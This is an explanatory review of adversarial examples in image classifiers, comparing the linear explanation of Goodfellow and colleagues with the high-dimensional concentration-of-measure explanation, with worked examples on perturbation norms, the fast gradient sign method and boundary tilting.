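# Adversarial examples: how the linear explanation and the high-dimensional volume explanation are related

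## What adversarial examples are and how the question arose

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. The inputs are most often images, and the change is usually too small for a person to notice. The term dates from 2013, and researchers have since proposed several explanations. Two of them depend on the input dimension n, the number of values in each input. A greyscale digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, has 28 × 28 pixels, so n = 784. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so n = 150,528.

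In a well-known example, the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then moved every value in the image up or down by 0.007, which on the network's scale is the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. They chose each direction by computing which one would increase the network's error. A person still sees the same panda, but GoogLeNet labelled the new image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

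Such failures occur in classifiers that do well on ordinary inputs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which introduced the term, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained two small networks that misclassified only 1.64% and 1.54% of MNIST test digits. For each training digit, they then searched numerically for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. Both networks had classified all the training digits correctly, but changes of about 0.06 per pixel (a root-mean-square average, on pixel values between 0 and 1) made them misclassify every one. Random noise about five times as large raised the error rates only to 5.0% and 4.3%.

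The puzzle is that errors can be so rare and yet so close to most inputs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, describe this using the error set, which contains all the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The error rate is the probability that a random input falls in this set, and for a good classifier it is tiny. The average distance from a random input to the nearest error is also small, although one would expect such rare errors to be far away. Szegedy and colleagues had pictured the errors as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an input rarely hits. This fits their results with noise but doesn't explain why almost every input has a pocket next to it.

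The linear explanation, proposed by Goodfellow and colleagues, attributes adversarial examples to the classifier. Near each input, the classifier's output is close to a weighted sum of the input values, so an attacker can shift every value slightly up or down, depending on its weight, to push the output toward an error. Each shift has very little effect, but the effects of thousands of them add up.

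Gilmer and colleagues proposed the concentration explanation, which attributes adversarial examples to properties of the input space. If inputs are spread evenly enough in a high-dimensional space, almost every input lies near any region of non-negligible volume. Unless a classifier is nearly perfect, the inputs it misclassifies form such a region, so almost every input is close to a misclassified one, whatever the shape of the classifier.

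Input dimension matters in both explanations, which raises the question of whether they are two views of one phenomenon. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, called them "more closely related than they might initially appear". The cause is still unsettled. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, left open whether the effect of dimension comes mainly from geometry and data or from the architecture of neural networks. Comparing the two explanations requires care in defining a small change, an input's distance from a boundary, and an error.

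### How large is a small perturbation?

The perturbation is a vector δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ), with one entry for each input value. The table gives three common measures of its size for a change of 0.01 in every coordinate.

| Measure | Definition | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ norm | the largest single change | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ℓ2 norm | √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), the Euclidean length | 0.1 | 1 |
| Mean squared error | (δ₁² + … + δₙ²)/n, the squared length divided by n | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

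The ℓ2 norm of this perturbation is 0.01 × √n, so it grows tenfold when n grows a hundredfold, even though no single value changes by more. Other distances grow at the same rate. The space of all images with pixel values in a range of length 1 is a cube of side 1. Klartag (2025), in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*, computes the typical distance between two random points in this cube as √(n/6), which is about 4.1 at n = 100 and 41 at n = 10,000. The perturbation in the table is about 2.4% of that distance in both cases.

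The perturbation budget ε is the size of the largest perturbation the attacker may use. How small a given budget is depends on the norm and on the number of coordinates n. An ℓ2 budget of 1, spread evenly, allows a change of 0.1 per coordinate at n = 100 but only 0.01 at n = 10,000. So if a theorem places a misclassified input within a constant ℓ2 distance of most inputs for every n, the mean squared change per coordinate needed to reach it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With a fixed ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, the largest allowed ℓ2 length instead grows as coordinates are added. In the panda example, the ℓ∞ change is 0.007, but the ℓ2 length over 150,528 values is about 2.7.

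The measures also differ for perturbations that change only a few coordinates. At n = 10,000, changing one coordinate by 1 gives the same ℓ2 norm and mean squared error as changing every coordinate by 0.01, but an ℓ∞ norm 100 times larger.

### The distance to a flat boundary

Linear classifiers also have this weakness. Szegedy and colleagues attacked a classifier that has no hidden layers and computes its scores as weighted sums of the pixels. It misclassified 7.4% of test digits before the attack. An average change of 0.062 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero, and the neural networks needed about the same change. For linear classifiers, one can calculate the smallest successful perturbation exactly.

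A linear classifier for two classes has one weight for each input value, w = (w₁, …, wₙ), and a constant b. For an input x, it computes the clean score w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and the sign of the score determines the predicted class. The inputs with score zero form the boundary, which is a line for n = 2, a plane for n = 3 and the flat equivalent in higher dimensions. Each side of the boundary is a half-space.

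Adding δ to the input changes the score from w·x + b to w·x + b + w·δ. The perturbed input reaches the boundary when w·δ cancels the clean score, and any further step in the same direction flips the prediction. Whether an attacker can flip the prediction therefore depends on how large |w·δ| can be within the budget ε.

With an ℓ∞ budget, each δᵢ can be anything between −ε and ε, so coordinate i can change the score by at most ε|wᵢ|. The attacker reaches this maximum in every coordinate by setting δᵢ = ε sign(wᵢ) to raise the score, or δᵢ = −ε sign(wᵢ) to lower it. The total change has size ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of the weights.

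An ℓ2 budget limits the length of the perturbation, ‖δ‖₂, to ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖₂ ‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points along w or directly against it. The largest change in the score is therefore ε‖w‖₂, and the perturbation that achieves it makes larger changes to coordinates with larger weights.

The norm of w that appears in each result is the dual norm of the one that limits the perturbation: ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ budget, ℓ2 for an ℓ2 budget. (In general the dual of ℓp is ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1.) Setting the largest change equal to the size of the clean score and solving for ε gives the distance from x to the boundary:

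distance = |w·x + b| / (dual norm of w)

With n = 2, w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (2, 1), the clean score is 10. The ℓ2 distance from x to the boundary is 10/5 = 2, and the nearest boundary point is (0.8, −0.6). The ℓ∞ distance is 10/7, or about 1.43, and the attacker reaches the boundary by lowering both coordinates by that amount.

Adding input coordinates may change both the clean score and the dual norm in this formula. The distance shrinks as the input dimension n grows only if the dual norm grows faster than the clean score.

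### Why most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator

The concentration explanation depends on a fact about volume that has no counterpart in three dimensions. The standard illustration is the sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the set of points with x₁² + … + xₙ² = 1. Any direction can serve as the north pole. If we choose the direction of the first coordinate, the equator is the set of points on the sphere with x₁ = 0.

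The squares of a random point's n coordinates on the unit sphere add up to 1, and by symmetry each square has the same average, 1/n. A typical coordinate is therefore about 1/√n in size. Gilmer and colleagues use a more precise result, that for large n a single coordinate approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n. On the ordinary sphere, where n = 3, the band of points whose first coordinate lies between −0.1 and 0.1 contains exactly 10% of the surface. The band contains about 68% at n = 100 and about 99.8% at n = 1,000. At n = 10,000, less than one part in 10²² of the surface lies outside it.

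Klartag gives a short proof that the band fills up in this way. When the first two coordinates of a random point on the sphere are dropped, the remaining n − 2 are uniformly distributed over the solid ball of radius 1 in n − 2 dimensions. If the first coordinate is at least s in absolute value, the remaining n − 2 coordinates have squares that sum to at most 1 − s², so they give a point in a smaller ball of radius √(1 − s²). Volume in n − 2 dimensions scales with the radius to the power n − 2, so the probability that the first coordinate is this large is at most (1 − s²)^((n−2)/2). For s = 0.1 and n = 1,000, that is 0.99⁴⁹⁹, or about 0.7%. The true figure is lower, but the bound already falls exponentially as n grows.

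The choice of pole was arbitrary, so most of the surface lies near any given equator. In high dimension, a typical point has a small component in almost any given direction, because its unit length is shared among so many coordinates. It can therefore lie in the bands around many different equators at once, whereas in three dimensions the bands around two different equators overlap only in small patches. If one of two random points is taken as the pole, the other is almost certainly close to the equator, so the two points are nearly at right angles and about √2 apart.

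The concentration explanation relies on the fact that almost every point of a high-dimensional sphere is in or very close to any set that makes up half of the surface. This holds for the southern hemisphere because most of the northern half lies within a few multiples of 1/√n of the equator. It also holds for any other set of that size, however scattered or oddly shaped, because the isoperimetric inequality guarantees that no such set has fewer points near it than a hemisphere. The lecture notes *Measure Concentration for the Sphere* show that the points within distance r of such a set make up at least 1 − 2e^(−nr²/2) of the surface. At n = 10,000 and r = 0.04, that is more than 99.9% of the surface, even though two points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

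A distribution shows concentration of measure when almost all of its probability lies close to any set that holds half of it. Uniform distributions on high-dimensional spheres and cubes have this property. A distribution made up of a few small, well-separated clumps may not have it, and whether natural images are distributed that way is an empirical question.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

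Researchers have also defined a successful attack in different ways. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted these definitions by what they compare with the classifier's label for the perturbed input. Here, h is the classifier's label, c is the true label, x is the original input and x′ is the perturbed input.

- **Prediction change:** h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier's answer is different from before. Szegedy and colleagues used this definition.
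- **Error region:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier is wrong about the new input. This is the sense in which Gilmer and colleagues measure the distance to an error.
- **Corrupted instance:** h(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier no longer recovers the true label of the original input.

If the classifier labels x correctly, the prediction change and corrupted instance definitions are equivalent. If the perturbation is too small to change the true label, a condition that Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity, the corrupted instance and error region definitions are equivalent. When both conditions hold, all three definitions agree. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that both conditions nearly hold in practice, since classifiers are accurate and small perturbations almost never change what a picture shows.

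The definitions can give very different results when small changes to an input can change its correct answer. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs that are strings of random bits, with rules of the form "answer yes if all the bits on this list are 1". Suppose the true rule lists 4 bits and the classifier has learned a list of 100 that includes those 4. On average, 50 of the 100 listed bits are 0 in a random input, and an attacker must flip all of these to change the classifier's answer from no to yes. The classifier is therefore very robust by their formula for prediction change. But an attacker who wants the classifier to be wrong need only set the 4 bits of the true rule to 1, which takes 2 flips on average. The correct answer is then yes, but the classifier still answers no.

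The other case in which the choice of definition matters is a perfect classifier. Under the error-region definition, it has no adversarial examples at any budget, because it has no errors. Under the other two definitions it can have many, because a small step can move an input that is close to the true border between two classes across it, and the classifier then correctly changes its answer. A theorem about the distance to the error set therefore doesn't apply to a perfect classifier, though a theorem about prediction change can.

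## 2014: the linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues explained only tentatively how such rare pockets of error could lie next to almost every input. They suggested that the errors are spread among the inputs as densely as the rational numbers (fractions) are among the real numbers.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) turned this analogy into a classifier meant to separate positive numbers from negative ones. It classifies every irrational number correctly and every rational number incorrectly. A real number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the error rate is zero, yet there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every number. Such pockets are therefore logically possible, but the analogy doesn't explain why training would produce this rule.

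The usual explanation for adversarial examples was that deep networks are strongly non-linear. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues had described a network's output as a highly non-linear function of its input. Tanay and Griffin read this as the paper's proposed source of the pockets, although the paper doesn't derive the pockets from non-linearity. Linear classifiers are a problem for this explanation because they are about as easy to fool, even though their single flat boundary leaves no room for pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in 2014, started from the linear case and concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

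### From pixel precision to εmn

Their argument begins with the limited precision of the input. An 8-bit image file stores each value as one of 256 levels and discards anything finer than 1/255 of the full range. If every entry of a perturbation is smaller than that, the file format could discard the whole perturbation, so a classifier should give the original and perturbed inputs the same label, assuming the classes are well separated and no picture is right on the border between them. It is therefore natural to limit the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm, which is the absolute value of its largest entry.

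Within that budget, the perturbation that raises a linear score most is δ = ε sign(w), and it changes the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). Let m be the average size of a weight, that is, the average of the |wᵢ|. The sum has n terms with average m, so it equals mn, and the score changes by

ε × m × n

The input dimension enters this formula only as the number of terms in the sum. The table shows the result for m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the budget in the panda example.

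| Input | n | Change in score, εmn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 greyscale image | 100 | 0.007 |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.055 |
| 224 × 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 10.5 |

Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier for two classes, converts a score s into a probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A clean score of 5 gives a probability of 99.3%. Lowering the score by 0.007 leaves the probability at 99.3%, but lowering it by 10.5, to −5.5, reduces the probability to 0.4%, even though no input value moves by more than 0.007 in either case.

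Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to "accidental steganography". Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking picture. A linear classifier's score responds to whatever pattern lines up best with its weights, so a faint pattern that matches the weights everywhere can affect the score more than a much stronger one that doesn't.

The table keeps the average weight m at 0.01 while n grows about 1,500-fold, but the 2014 paper gives no reason why m should stay the same. Godfrey and colleagues state explicitly that the sum of the |wᵢ| grows in proportion to n provided that the scale of the weights is fixed. In practice, the scale usually isn't fixed. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that engineers normally start training from random weights whose variance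 is proportional to 1/n, which keeps the scores at a similar size whatever the number of inputs. The average weight is then proportional to 1/√n, so εmn grows only as √n.

If m is 0.01 at n = 100 and shrinks in this way, it is about 0.00026 at n = 150,528, and the score changes by 0.27 instead of 10.5. If m shrank in proportion to 1/n, the change would not grow with n. The calculation also compares the change with the clean score, which it assumes stays the same as n grows. Tanay and Griffin disputed that assumption.

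### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network has many layers of weights rather than a single vector w, so the calculation doesn't apply to it directly. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that networks are still close enough to linear for the same kind of perturbation to work, and they cited the units that engineers build networks from. A rectified linear unit passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Networks made of these units consist of linear pieces. Sigmoid units follow an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, but engineers tune them to operate mostly in the middle, where the curve is nearly straight. Engineers make these choices because nearly linear networks are easier to train, but if the hypothesis is right, the choices also make the networks easy to attack.

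To find a substitute for w, the authors used the cost J(θ, x, y), the number that training tries to make small. It measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on input x when the correct label is y. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the cost changes as each input value changes. For a small perturbation δ,

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + δ·∇ₓJ

The right-hand side is linear in δ, with the gradient in the place of the weights. The perturbation that increases it most within an ℓ∞ budget is therefore

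δ = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method. With three input values, a gradient of (0.3, −0.02, 0.1) and ε = 0.01, the perturbation is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01), and the predicted rise in loss is 0.01 × (0.3 + 0.02 + 0.1) = 0.0042. The second value changes by as much as the first but contributes much less to the rise.

Backpropagation, which training already uses to compute gradients for the weights, also gives the gradient for the input, so an attack takes little more than one pass through the network. The numerical search of Szegedy and colleagues had required a slow optimisation for every image. The fast method is exact for logistic regression, because the loss depends on the input only through the score w·x + b, so the step that pushes the score furthest toward the wrong side also raises the loss most. For a network the method is an approximation, and it should work badly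 if the loss curves sharply within the allowed perturbation.

### One step is enough

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on several classifiers. The softmax classifier in the table extends logistic regression to more than two classes. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with n = 3,072. Confidence is the probability that a classifier assigns to its own answer.

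| Task | Classifier | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3s against 7s | Logistic regression | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| MNIST, ten digits | Softmax, no hidden layers | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, ten digits | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Before the attack, logistic regression misclassified 1.6% of the 3s and 7s. A single step in a direction computed from a linear approximation was enough to make both the networks and the linear classifiers misclassify most inputs.

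The budgets are large, however. MNIST pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.25 is about 64 times the smallest step in an 8-bit file, and the precision argument doesn't apply. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" justifies this budget separately, on the grounds that MNIST pixels are almost all either ink or blank, so a classifier should tolerate shifts of this size, and that people can still read the digits. The rescaled CIFAR-10 images have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so a change of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation. Only the panda image shows the effect at the limit of 8-bit precision.

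The success of one step is also indirect evidence of linearity. It shows that the network makes an error at the end of the step, but the loss could curve along the way and still end up high enough for an error. From 2019 onward, other researchers directly measured how closely networks match their linear approximations.

### Broad regions instead of pockets

Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST image of a 4 along the fast-gradient direction by varying amounts and recorded a maxout network's scores for all ten digits. The scores followed nearly straight segments. The wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε, whereas a slightly longer or shorter step should miss errors confined to tiny pockets. The linear view predicts this persistence because any direction with a positive component along the gradient raises the cost, and a long enough step in it leads to an error. The plot follows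 only one image along one line, so it can't show how common such regions are.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also cites as evidence that an adversarial example made for one classifier often fools another, and that both then tend to give the same wrong answer. Separate networks would have little reason to agree if each had its own scattered pockets of adversarial examples. The paper proposes that these networks all resemble the linear classifier that one would learn from the same data. In a test of this idea, a softmax classifier classified adversarial examples that were built for a maxout network and had fooled it. When the softmax classifier also erred, it chose the same wrong digit as the network 84.6% of the time.

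For comparison, Goodfellow et al. used a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose score for a class is high only near a stored template and falls off in every direction. It agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of the cases where both erred. This lower rate fits the linear view, but it is far above the roughly 11% expected from choosing at random among nine wrong digits. Goodfellow et al. inferred that the RBF network itself behaves in a partly linear way, and they acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

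The RBF network was also the only classifier in the study that did not make confident mistakes. The attack raised its error rate to 55.4%, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test digits. This supports the idea that linearity causes confident errors far from the training data. The finding did not lead to a practical defence, because deeper RBF networks, and other networks with enough curvature to resist the attack, still had high error rates on the training set after training.

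Experiments also counted against two other explanations. The first was that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks, in which case averaging several networks should remove them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and attacked their combined output, which was still wrong on 91.1% of the perturbed digits. Others had suspected that classifiers fail because they learn only to separate the classes and not what real digits look like. A model trained to capture the distribution of the digits misclassified 97.5% of perturbed digits, compared with 0.88% of clean ones.

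### Training on adversarial examples and on noise

The linear explanation doesn't imply that every network is vulnerable. A network with enough hidden units can in principle keep its output constant around each training point and still separate the classes, which a linear classifier cannot do. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to teach a network this behaviour through adversarial training. At each stage, they computed fast-gradient perturbations against the current network and gave the clean and perturbed images equal weight in the loss. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the error rate on perturbed images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%.

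Any exposure to altered images might have had this effect, so the paper also reports two control networks trained on images with random noise. The noise for the first added or subtracted ε at random for each pixel. The noise for the second changed each pixel by an amount drawn uniformly from the range −ε to ε. The first network misclassified 86.2% of fast-gradient examples and the second 90.4%, so training on noise of the same maximum size gave almost no protection.

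"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives a reason based on the same sum that produces εmn. Random changes are as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so their expected total effect is zero for any set of weights. They rarely cancel completely, but if all n weights have size m, random changes of ±ε typically move the score by only about εm√n, whereas the chosen signs move it by εmn. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, the chosen signs move the score about √784 = 28 times as far. Noisy training images therefore almost never contain the pattern that the network would have to learn to resist. The same cancellation explains why Szegedy and colleagues found networks so tolerant of random noise.

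### Input dimension in the 2014 experiments

The formula εmn predicts that a perturbation's effect grows with n, but none of these experiments varied n alone. Each dataset was used at only one input size. The budgets fall from 0.25 for MNIST to 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.007 for the panda photograph, but this does not establish that larger inputs need smaller perturbations, because "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" chose these budgets and did not search for the smallest ones that work. The subject of the images, the scaling of the pixel values, the architecture and the number of classes also changed from one dataset to the next.

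The controls don't isolate the effect of n either. Adversarial training changed the weights but left the images at 784 pixels, and the RBF comparison changed the type of classifier. Together they support the claim that near-linear behaviour makes a classifier easy to attack at the image sizes tested. The results would have been the same if the vulnerability came from some other property of the trained weights, unrelated to the number of pixels.

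A direct test would be to train the same type of classifier on the same pictures at several resolutions and attack each version with the same budget per pixel. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later ran experiments of this kind, as did Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues with natural photographs. Even in these experiments, changing the resolution can change the average weight and the clean score as well as n, and an attack has to move the score further if the clean score has grown.

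## From 2016: the objection that the clean score grows too

The growth of εmn makes a linear classifier easier to fool only if the clean score grows more slowly. In 2016, Tanay and Griffin argued that it doesn't, because the clean score w·x is also a sum of n terms. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as the image gets larger, they argued, both sums grow in proportion to n and their ratio stays the same. With 100 times as many pixels, the perturbation moves the score 100 times as far, but it also has to overcome a clean score 100 times as large.

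### MNIST at 200 × 200 pixels

To test this, Tanay and Griffin enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which raised n from 784 to 40,000. They interpolated the new pixels from the old ones and added random noise of up to 0.05 to every pixel in both versions. They then trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on each version. An SVM is a classifier that places its flat boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the classes. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%.

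They then moved all the test digits the same ℓ2 distance toward the wrong side of the boundary and increased this distance until 99% of the digits were misclassified. The distance was 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, so the large images were nearly seven times as hard to attack by ℓ2 length. But the root-mean-square change per pixel was about the same, 4.6/28 ≈ 0.16 for the small images and 31/200 ≈ 0.16 for the large ones, so the perturbation looked almost equally strong even though n was fifty times larger.

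A change of 0.16 per pixel is easy to see. The perturbation also has a recognisable shape, resembling the average 3 minus the average 7. The perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet was invisible and looked like fine-grained noise. Tanay and Griffin concluded that the errors of linear classifiers on MNIST are a different and weaker phenomenon that doesn't explain why deep networks fail on photographs.

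### A linear classifier without adversarial examples

Goodfellow and colleagues claimed in 2014 that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to cause adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin constructed a counterexample from two classes of 100 × 100 images. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is all black (0) in one class and all white (1) in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right.

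Suppose that each of the 5,000 pixels on the right has a weight of 1 and that b = −2,500. The clean score is then −2,500 for a black right half and +2,500 for a white one. Changing every pixel by 0.007 moves the score by 35, or 1.4% of the clean score. To reach the boundary, the attacker must change every pixel on the right by 0.5, whatever the resolution. This turns the right half mid-grey, and a person would also place such an image midway between the classes. A larger change produces a genuine member of the other class.

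The example is artificial, as its inventors admitted, but one counterexample refutes a claim that a condition is sufficient. Something else must distinguish the linear classifiers that are easy to fool from those that aren't.

### A boundary tilted close to the data

Tanay and Griffin proposed that the difference lies in the angle of the boundary. Real images vary a lot in some directions of the input space and hardly at all in others. A boundary can separate the classes well and still lie close to the data if it is tilted toward a direction in which the data barely vary.

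The simplest case has two pixels that always have the same value, x. A classifier with weights (1, 1) gives the score 2x, and so does one with weights (11, −9), so the two agree on every natural input. But an attacker can change the pixels separately. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the largest change in the score is 2ε for the first classifier and 20ε for the second, so fooling the second takes only a tenth of the budget. The data have no variance in the direction in which the two pixels differ, so testing on ordinary images can't detect the second classifier's large weight there.

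Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt relative to the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class whose average image is closer. Its weight vector points from one average to the other. The deviation angle is the angle between this vector and the weight vector of the classifier under study. If the studied classifier's boundary passes through the midpoint between the two averages, the ℓ2 distance from either average to the boundary is D cos(angle), where D is the distance from either average to the midpoint. This distance is D/2 at 60° and approaches zero as the angle approaches 90°.

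A large tilt need not reduce accuracy much. In one calculation, the data follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Increasing the boundary's tilt toward the second direction from 9° to 81° changes the classifier's label for only 0.2% of inputs. If the second direction is at right angles to the line between the class averages, the tilt brings both averages to about a sixth of their original distance from the boundary.

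Training might produce such a tilt through overfitting, in which a classifier fits accidents of its training images. To show this, Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the black and white half-images with pure noise, so no classifier could have an error rate below 2.5% on new images. An SVM with regularisation, a penalty on large weights, had a deviation angle of about 3° and remained hard to fool. Without regularisation, the SVM classified every training image correctly, including the noise, but its deviation angle was about 87° and barely visible perturbations fooled it. Both classifiers were linear and had n = 10,000.

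On the original MNIST 3s and 7s, gradually weakening the SVM's regularisation raised the deviation angle from about 4° to 83°. The tilt improved accuracy on test digits up to an intermediate setting, where the error rate was lowest. Beyond that, the SVM only fitted the training set more closely. With the weakest regularisation, the perturbations became faint and noise-like, as they are for GoogLeNet.

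The most extreme case came from whitening, a standard preprocessing step that rescales the data to have the same variance in every direction. An SVM trained on whitened digits misclassified only 1.5% of test digits, but a perturbation of about 10⁻¹⁸ could change its classification. Numerical rounding had left traces of variance in directions where the digits don't vary, and whitening magnified these traces until they dominated the weights. The images still had 784 pixels, so a linear classifier's vulnerability can change by many orders of magnitude with no change in n.

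Tanay and Griffin suggested that a non-linear version of the same tilting makes deep networks vulnerable. They based this hypothesis on how similar the perturbations look and did not test it on a network.

### Copied pixels and independent pixels

The ratio objection assumes that the clean score grows in proportion to n, but whether it does depends on how the pixels are related. Suppose every pixel has mean zero and standard deviation σ, and all the weights have size m. An attack with an ℓ∞ budget of ε changes the score by εmn however the pixels are related, so only the clean score needs to be worked out.

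If someone enlarges an image by copying each pixel r times, and the classifier gives every copy the same weight, each term of w·x appears r times. The clean score and the effect of the attack both grow r-fold, so their ratio stays the same, as Tanay and Griffin claimed.

If the additional pixels are independent of the old ones, the terms wᵢxᵢ largely cancel, as they do for random noise, and the typical clean score is only σm√n. The ratio of the attack's effect to the clean score is

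εmn / (σm√n) = (ε/σ)√n

This grows without limit, even though the weights and pixels have the same distributions at every n. Tanay and Griffin's condition for their argument is therefore too weak, because it doesn't account for correlations between pixels.

Both cases are instances of an image with g independent pixels and r copies of each, so that n = gr. If the copies have equal weights, the typical clean score is σmr√g and the attack changes it by εmrg. The ratio of the change to the clean score is (ε/σ)√g, which depends on the number of independent pixels but not on the number of copies. The table gives this ratio for ε = 0.007 and σ = 0.25.

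| Image | n | Independent pixels, g | Attack's effect ÷ typical clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image | 784 | 784 | 0.78 |
| Enlarged by copying | 40,000 | 784 | 0.78 |
| All pixels independent | 40,000 | 40,000 | 5.6 |

Interpolated pixels add no detail to the digit, so they are close to copies, and the formula therefore predicts the result of the MNIST test. That test shows that magnifying a picture doesn't by itself make a linear classifier easier to fool, but it can't show what happens when a larger image contains new information. In the black and white half-images, all 5,000 pixels on the right are copies of one pixel, so g = 1 for the part of the image that the classifier uses.

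The formula also assumes that the pixels have mean zero within each class. If every pixel is on average slightly brighter in one class than in the other, these differences add up in proportion to n, and the clean score again grows as fast as the attack's effect on it. But the classifier also becomes more accurate as n grows, so a fair comparison has to hold its error rate fixed.

### Random weights on enlarged photographs

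Simon-Gabriel and colleagues studied the question for neural networks. They doubted that the data were the cause, because neighbouring pixels become more strongly correlated as resolution rises and a sharper picture should be easier to classify. They therefore examined a network's weights before training.

The growth of εmn as √n for a single layer of such weights carries over to deep networks. In a network with n inputs, one layer of 100 hidden rectified linear units, and one output, the derivative of the output with respect to one pixel is a sum over 100 paths, one through each hidden unit. A path contributes the product of its two weights if its hidden unit is active, and nothing otherwise. Under He initialisation, the usual scheme for such networks, the variance of a weight is 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit, so it is 2/n in the first layer and 2/100 in the second. The average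 square of a path's contribution is therefore proportional to 1/(100n). Because the weights have random signs, the average square of the derivative is the sum of these averages over the 100 paths, which is proportional to 1/n. Wider or additional layers add paths but reduce the variance of the weights to match.

Each pixel's derivative is thus about 1/√n in size, whatever the architecture. The ℓ2 norm of the n derivatives doesn't depend on n, but their ℓ1 norm is proportional to n × 1/√n = √n. The ℓ1 norm determines the effect of an ℓ∞ attack to first order, and the initialisation keeps the clean score at a constant size, so the ratio of the attack's effect to the clean score grows as √n.

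The effect of an ℓ2 attack depends on how the perturbation's maximum ℓ2 length changes with n. If the maximum is fixed, the effect is the same at every n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argued that the maximum should grow as √n, because this keeps the perturbation's strength constant relative to the image. The effect then grows as √n too.

These theorems describe untrained networks. To test whether the growth persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64, 128 × 128 and 256 × 256 by copying pixels, which increases n from 3,072 to 196,608. At each size they trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters and nearly the same structure. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small gradient steps and keeps the perturbation within the budget after each one. The ℓ∞ budget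 was 0.08% of the pixel range at every size.

Accuracy on clean images did not depend on n, but the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √n after ordinary training, and the attack changed more labels on larger images. The number of changed labels depends on both quantities in the ratio. The growth was essentially the same in a companion test that shrank larger photographs.

These images were pure copies, yet larger ones were easier to attack, which seems to contradict the MNIST test. The likely reason is that the two kinds of classifier weight copies differently. A regularised SVM spreads weight evenly across the copies of a pixel, because this minimises the sum of squared weights for a given total. A randomly initialised network starts with a different weight on each copy. If the signs are random, the weights on r copies largely cancel in the clean score, which grows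 only as √r, while an attacker who changes each copy separately gains in proportion to r. The ratio of the attacker's gain to the clean score then grows as √n, even though the image contains no new information.

Such differences between the weights on copies of a pixel tilt the classifier toward directions in which the data doesn't vary, as with the weights (11, −9). Ordinary training can't remove these differences from a linear classifier, because each training step changes a weight in proportion to the value of its pixel. All copies of a pixel therefore receive the same change, and the initial differences remain. It is less certain that the same mechanism explains the growth in trained convolutional networks, but two further results are consistent with it.

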